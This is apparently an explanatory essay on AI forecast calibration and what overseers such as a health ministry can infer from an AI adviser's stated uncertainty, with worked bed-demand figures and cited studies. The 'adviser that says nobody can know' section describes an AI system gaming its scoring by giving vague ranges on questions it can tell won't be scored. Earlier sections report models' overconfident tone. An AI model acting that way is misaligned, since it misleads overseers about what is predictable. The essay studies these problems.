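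All these methods need past questions like the new one, but a regime change makes new questions unlike past ones. If a tester corrects price forecasts using only years of hyperinflation, the record contains no case in which a currency reform stopped the rise. Past reforms in other countries could help, but there are few. The 12 hyperinflations that Merrill and colleagues studied would be enough to correct a 90% range, using the largest miss among the 12 as the correction, but too few to correct a 95% range. Even the 90% correction would assume that the next hyperinflation resembles those 12.

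When a model answers nearly all the available questions correctly, a probe has few examples of doubt to learn from, but researchers can sometimes create them. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, researchers impaired copies of each model, either by randomly switching off parts of the network or by training it to forget. Probes trained on the impaired copies gave better calibrated confidence on hard questions when used on the original models. Making a model forget facts reproduces ignorance, but it doesn't provide examples of how events such as a currency reform turn out. For those, a tester would need more history or a simulation that includes such breaks.

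## Why it matters for people who oversee decisions made on AI advice

Since no correction makes a model's ranges right for every question, somebody has to decide how far to trust them. That person may be a health official, a judge or a loan manager who answers for a decision and takes advice from an AI system. The argument that such overseers need an adviser who knows which matters are unpredictable has four premises:

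1. An overseer must decide whether to follow the advice, hedge against its being wrong, wait, or look for more information.
2. The right choice depends on how predictable the matter is.
3. Overseers often cannot judge that for themselves.
4. They therefore rely on the adviser's own account of how predictable it is.

If all four hold, an adviser whose best guesses are excellent can still cause bad decisions by giving the wrong idea of how far off those guesses may be.

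### Ordering hospital beds

Suppose a health ministry has to set up treatment beds before an epidemic wave and can't add any once it starts. Each missing bed is nine times as bad as each unused one, the same ratio that the pinball loss uses for a p90. The ministry should therefore add beds until the chance of a shortage falls to one in ten, which means setting up enough to meet the p90 for demand.

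Suppose also that demand follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 100 beds and a log-spread (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of demand) of 1. The p90 is 100 × e^1.28, or about 360. If a model has the right median but its log-spread is 0.5, its p90 is 100 × e^0.64, or about 190. A ministry that stocks 190 beds will run short 26% of the time instead of 10%.

| Forecast that the ministry uses | Beds stocked | Chance of a shortage | Average cost, in unused beds |
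|---|---|---|---|
| Median only | 100 | 50% | 822 |
| Log-spread of 0.5 | 190 | 26% | 586 |
| Log-spread of 1 (correct) | 360 | 10% | 477 |
| Log-spread of 2 | 1,298 | 0.5% | 1,163 |

All four forecasts have the same median, so they would score equally on a test of single-number accuracy. Compared with the correct forecast, the narrow one costs 23% more and the one that is too wide costs more than twice as much, so telling the model to be cautious about everything isn't a safe choice for an overseer.

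The stated spread also affects whether the ministry looks for more information. If it believed the narrow forecast, it would expect an average cost of only 133, so it would refuse to pay 300 for a survey that revealed demand exactly, but the survey would save it 586. Such a survey is possible only if the missing information already exists, for example because most future patients are already infected. If demand depends on events that have not happened yet, the ministry can only wait or hedge, perhaps by renting beds that it can return.

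Some decisions don't depend on how predictable the outcome is. If being one bed short were as bad as having one bed unused, the ministry should stock the median of 100 whatever the spread. Sometimes the same action is best for every plausible outcome. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes a possible case. In March and April 2020, the UK government relied partly on CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London, as it moved towards lockdown. Researchers later replaced the simulation's uncertain inputs with ranges of plausible values and ran it thousands of times. In one scenario, the average death toll was almost double that of the single run in Imperial's report, and in rare runs the toll was five to six times higher. Higher death tolls would only have strengthened the case for lockdown, so knowing the spread might not have changed that decision, though it could have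 changed how many beds a hospital ordered.

Better forecasters won't remove the need to know the spread either. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that always answering 50% scores 50 on ForecastBench and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best AI systems score 68.8.

### Whether overseers can find the spread elsewhere

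People have a rough sense of what is predictable. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked about 200 people to rate questions from 1 (random) to 7 (knowable). The average rating was 6.4 for which of two oceans is larger, 3.1 for which of two cities would have more rainy days the following May, and 2.4 for which team would win an American football game.

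But people disagree about how knowable events of the same kind are. In another study, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 tournament games and rated how knowable some of the results were. The table compares the quarter of responses with the highest knowability ratings to the quarter with the lowest.

| Responses | Average rating | Median probability, where above 50% | Share of forecasts at 0% or 100% |
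|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowable quarter | 5.0 | 85% | 16% |
| Least knowable quarter | 2.8 | 70% | 0% |

All the fans saw the same official team rankings. People who thought a matter was more knowable were generally better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but they were also more overconfident.

Wording changed people's forecasts as well. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 34 fans of professional basketball how likely the Chicago Bulls were to beat the Detroit Pistons on 21 March, and the average answer was 72%. Another 41 fans, who were told that the teams would also play in February and April, gave an average of 63%. A person whose sense of predictability shifts this easily is unlikely to notice that a log-spread of 0.5 should be 1. Overseers may also get less practice if AI systems make their forecasts for them. Harford argues that working through a forecast has value beyond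 the final number because it makes experts and decision-makers think about possible futures together.

Past records are a better substitute for the adviser's account. If the ministry has figures for 20 similar epidemic waves, it can estimate the log-spread with a standard error of about 16%, which is precise enough to tell 0.5 from 1. So the argument fails for routine matters with good records, because the overseer doesn't need the adviser to supply the spread. But many important decisions have no such record, and a regime change can make the record misleading. The past spread may also be too wide for an adviser that knows something useful about the coming wave. Someone also has to decide which past waves are similar, and the ministry may end up asking the AI system.

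It is easier to consult a second model than to find 20 similar epidemics for comparison. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. They gave chances of 7% and 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the probability, although the forecasters may have relied on the same evidence. It is little evidence of whether the question is predictable, since competent forecasters also agree that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. In the Fragile Families Challenge, too, the teams made similar predictions and failed to predict the outcomes of the same unusual children.

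Disagreement between models is more informative. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, note that developers can usually build many models with similar overall accuracy that reach different decisions about particular people. They propose measuring how often such models conflict on each person's case and treating a high rate as a sign that none of them can predict it reliably. The method only requires retraining the model, so it suits many kinds of system, though few overseers could retrain a large language model. A low rate of conflict can also mislead. If every model gives a borrower a 60% chance of repaying and the lender approves anyone above 50%, the models never conflict, yet if that estimate is right, about four in ten such borrowers will default.

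### How people read an AI system's confidence

Overseers could reasonably rely on an AI adviser's account of which matters are unpredictable if that account were good. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A model that gave 75% confidence for every answer would produce the same pattern. The result therefore suggests that stated confidence varies less than difficulty does. This is the error most likely to mislead an overseer about which matters are unpredictable.

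Some of a model's information about whether its answers are right also fails to reach the user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting mistakes.

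In a further experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the phrase matched the model's token probabilities. In those cases people were better at judging the answers, but their own decisions were no more accurate. Most participants knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers they rejected. A ministry ordering beds is better placed, because it can act on a wider range without knowing the true demand.

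A model's wording may matter too. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to say "sure" or "confident" about things they could find out, and "chance" or "likelihood" about random events. An official who reads "I am not sure how many beds you will need" in a model's answer may look for someone who is sure, whereas "There is a one in ten chance of needing more than 360" may lead the official to prepare for a range of outcomes. That officials would react this way is a guess, because the research was about how people describe their own uncertainty.

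Newer experiments show that displaying uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI system more often when it marked how uncertain individual tokens were. When it marked the uncertainty of relations within an answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the AI system's confidence and stays there after the system is removed. This made most users' confidence in themselves less accurate. An overseer who has worked with an overconfident model for a year may therefore be worse at checking it than a newcomer.

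People also don't always pay attention to a stated level of confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that the system's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without improving their accuracy more than the AI system's prediction alone did. Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether it gives the reader something to check.

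Ranges look more promising for the bed decision, since *AI, Take the Wheel* cites earlier research in which people decided better when they saw a range as well as a single estimate. But users may not ask for a range. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) attributes models' confident tone partly to training on the preferences of users, who like replies that sound certain.

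### Why poor ranges go unnoticed

A single bad outcome proves little. Suppose an overseer thinks the ministry's model is equally likely to be well calibrated, in which case shortages come 10% of the time, or too narrow, in which case they come 26% of the time. One shortage should raise her probability that the model is too narrow from 50% to only 72%, and one wave without a shortage should lower it from 50% to 45%.

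Ten outcomes are also too few to reliably tell a well-calibrated model from an overconfident one. In QuantSightBench, the better models' 90% ranges contained the true value about 75% of the time. If an overseer flags a model whenever seven or fewer of ten outcomes fall inside its ranges, she will flag a model with 75% coverage 47% of the time and wrongly flag one with 90% coverage 7% of the time. The model with 75% coverage will get at least nine of ten right about a quarter of the time.

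With 50 outcomes, an alarm triggered by nine or more misses would flag the worse model 91% of the time and falsely flag the better one 6% of the time. But a ministry that makes one such decision each quarter would need more than 12 years to collect 50 outcomes, and would have replaced the model several times by then. Pooling outcomes from different domains would be quicker, but errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

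An overseer can learn more by recording how large the errors are. In the bed example, the model's typical error, measured in logarithms, is twice what its stated spread implies. If demand is log-normal and the medians are right, a test of error size would detect this flaw after ten waves about 92% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a model whose stated spread is correct. But the ministry would need to know the true demand in every wave, and a full hospital may not record how many patients it turned away.

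Acting on a forecast can also make it harder to tell whether the forecast was right. If a model predicts 1,000 patients, the government closes schools, and only 200 patients arrive, the forecast may have been wrong or the closures may have worked. The government can reduce this problem by asking for separate forecasts with and without school closures, but it will see only the outcome of the policy it chose.

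### An adviser that says nobody can know

Advisers can also use unpredictability as an excuse. An official who says that the ministry might need anywhere from 8 to 1,300 beds will almost never be wrong, and nobody will blame him for a shortage. An AI system will tend to become vague too, even without fear of blame, if its training penalises wrong answers but not vague ones.

Proper scoring discourages this. The table gives the average interval score for 80% ranges on bed demand, taking logarithms first. Lower scores are better.

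| Stated log-spread | 80% range, beds | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53 to 190 | 4.4 |
| 1 (correct) | 28 to 360 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 8 to 1,298 | 5.2 |

The vague adviser gets the worst score, even though his range misses only 1% of the time. But this penalty applies only if someone learns the outcome and scores him. Nobody can score Alexander's question about colds until 2040, and by then both AI systems will be obsolete. A lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. An adviser faces no penalty for calling questions like these unpredictable.

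When a forecast is about a distant date, an overseer can sometimes score the adviser on a related question that will be settled sooner, such as whether a treatment for colds will reach large clinical trials by 2028. Good scores on such questions are some evidence that the adviser's range for the distant question is honest. They are weaker evidence if the adviser can tell which questions someone will score, and a date like 2040 makes it easy to tell that a question won't be scored soon. The overseer can also ask an adviser who gives a vague answer what information would narrow the range. If the adviser names a record that the ministry already has, the matter was more predictable than the adviser claimed.

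### Predictions about individual lives

Some critics think officials should usually not base decisions about people on predictions of their futures. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then using that prediction to make a decision about them. They found 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including tools for deciding whom to release before trial, which families to investigate for child maltreatment, whom to hire and whom to lend to.

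Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws that they think engineers cannot easily fix. One is that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. The others would remain a problem even if people's futures were predictable. For example, a tool may predict the wrong thing. Optum's ImpactPro used healthcare costs as a measure of healthcare needs, but some people with great needs have poor access to care. A decision can also change the outcome it was based on, since setting a higher bail may make a defendant more likely to reoffend. A tool may also fail in a new place. Some US jurisdictions detained too many people because they used a pretrial risk tool whose training data had a rate of violent reoffending more than ten times their own.

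Wang and colleagues illustrate the limits of prediction with a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. This is good evidence that the tool predicts poorly, but not that sepsis is inherently unpredictable, because a better tool or better data might have predicted it much better. The poor results of 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge are stronger evidence of a limit, but not proof.

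Defenders of these tools can reply that a judge without a risk score still has to guess whether a defendant will reoffend, so the fair comparison is between the tool and the judge. Weak predictions can also be useful for offering help. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 families will face eviction and a charity can help 100 of them. Choosing at random would reach about six of the 60. A weak model that found them at twice that rate would reach 12. The other 88 families would receive help they didn't need, which wastes money but does them little harm. If a landlord used the same model to reject those 100 families as tenants, he would turn away 88 who could have stayed. As with the beds, the right use of a prediction depends on both its accuracy and the consequences of each kind of error.

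Wang and colleagues leave room for this reply, since they call such systems illegitimate only by default and put the burden of proof on developers. In a February 2023 draft, they wrote that these concerns made predictive optimisation presumptively illegitimate. In the 2024 journal version, they wrote that the concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms", which a defender would have to answer with evidence that the tools deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their makers promise. All four later joined Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), including Matthew Salganik, who helped run the Fragile Families Challenge, in work on linking predictions to interventions. This approach evaluates the decision, not just the prediction.

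### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act has rules on transparency, human oversight and accuracy for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for listed uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and some systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

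| High-risk systems | Date from which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use or on sale | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems that were on the market before the rules apply will have to comply only if their makers change the design significantly.

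In the amended text of the EU AI Act on the European Commission's website, Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its level of accuracy, the metrics used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for specific people or groups. Article 14 requires a design that enables overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy".

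None of the three articles mentions calibration or requires a range or probability with each output. A developer could therefore declare that a forecasting tool's typical error is 20% and give every forecast without a range. The tool might be off by 2% on steady quantities and by far more on volatile ones, and the overseer would not know which kind a given forecast concerned. One could argue that Article 14 indirectly requires ranges because nobody can "correctly interpret" a forecast without knowing its uncertainty, but no court has ruled on this.

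Technical standards may fill some of the gap. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, explain that accuracy in the Act means how well a system does its job, not only the share of its answers that are right. In their example, a melanoma detector with 99.8% accuracy could be useless because melanoma is so rare that always answering "no melanoma" would score about as well. In April 2026 they found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision that settled what level is appropriate. They expected the standard on accuracy and robustness that European standards bodies were drafting to deal mostly with procedure and leave the hard choices to developers.

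Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act's wording on specific people already requires more, and that developers should measure how often equally accurate models disagree about a person and report this to the organisation using the system. That would warn a loan officer about some unreliable cases. It would help the health ministry less, because the ministry's forecast is about a number of beds, not a person. A general chatbot that an official consults about bed numbers may not count as high-risk, and then none of these articles would apply to its advice.

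### Checks an overseer can run

An overseer can test in an afternoon, before any outcomes are known, whether a model gives wider ranges for less predictable quantities. She can choose ten quantities that have been steady for years and ten that have swung widely, ask the model for a p10 and p90 for each, and divide each p90 by its p10. If the ratios for epidemics and small companies' share prices are about the same as those for city populations, the model is not adjusting its ranges. This test can't show whether the ranges are the right width.

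To check the widths, she needs outcomes that weren't in the model's training data. Unpublished records are the best source because they can supply 50 cases at once. A hospital group could give the model the first half of each past winter's admissions, with names and dates removed, and ask it to forecast the peak. Old news events are unsuitable because the training data may include their outcomes. The sample should include winters when admissions kept rising and winters when they didn't, in the proportions that occurred.

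She should score these forecasts separately for each domain and compare them with a simple baseline, such as the median and spread of past outcomes. In the bed example, a baseline with the right median and a log-spread of 1 would beat the narrow model by 3.5 to 4.4. If the model scores worse than the baseline in one domain, she can use the baseline's range there and still use the model elsewhere. Paying for a more elaborate AI system may not help. *Programming Prescience* (2026) found that added complexity often failed to improve forecasting bots, and that the people who built them tested them piecemeal.

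For live decisions, the overseer should ask for quantiles before a recommendation, specify the probability levels, and save the answers with the date. If the model's ranges have been too narrow in that domain, she can widen them with a conformal correction once she has enough past cases. She can also ask about the case as one of a group, such as how high demand would go in the worst two of 20 similar waves. Mentioning similar events made basketball fans' predictions less extreme, and she can easily try the same approach with a model.

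Finally, she can check whether the model uses its own range when it gives advice. In a fresh conversation, she can state the costs of missing and unused beds and ask how many to order. If the model earlier gave a p90 of 360 but now recommends 110, it isn't using its forecast.
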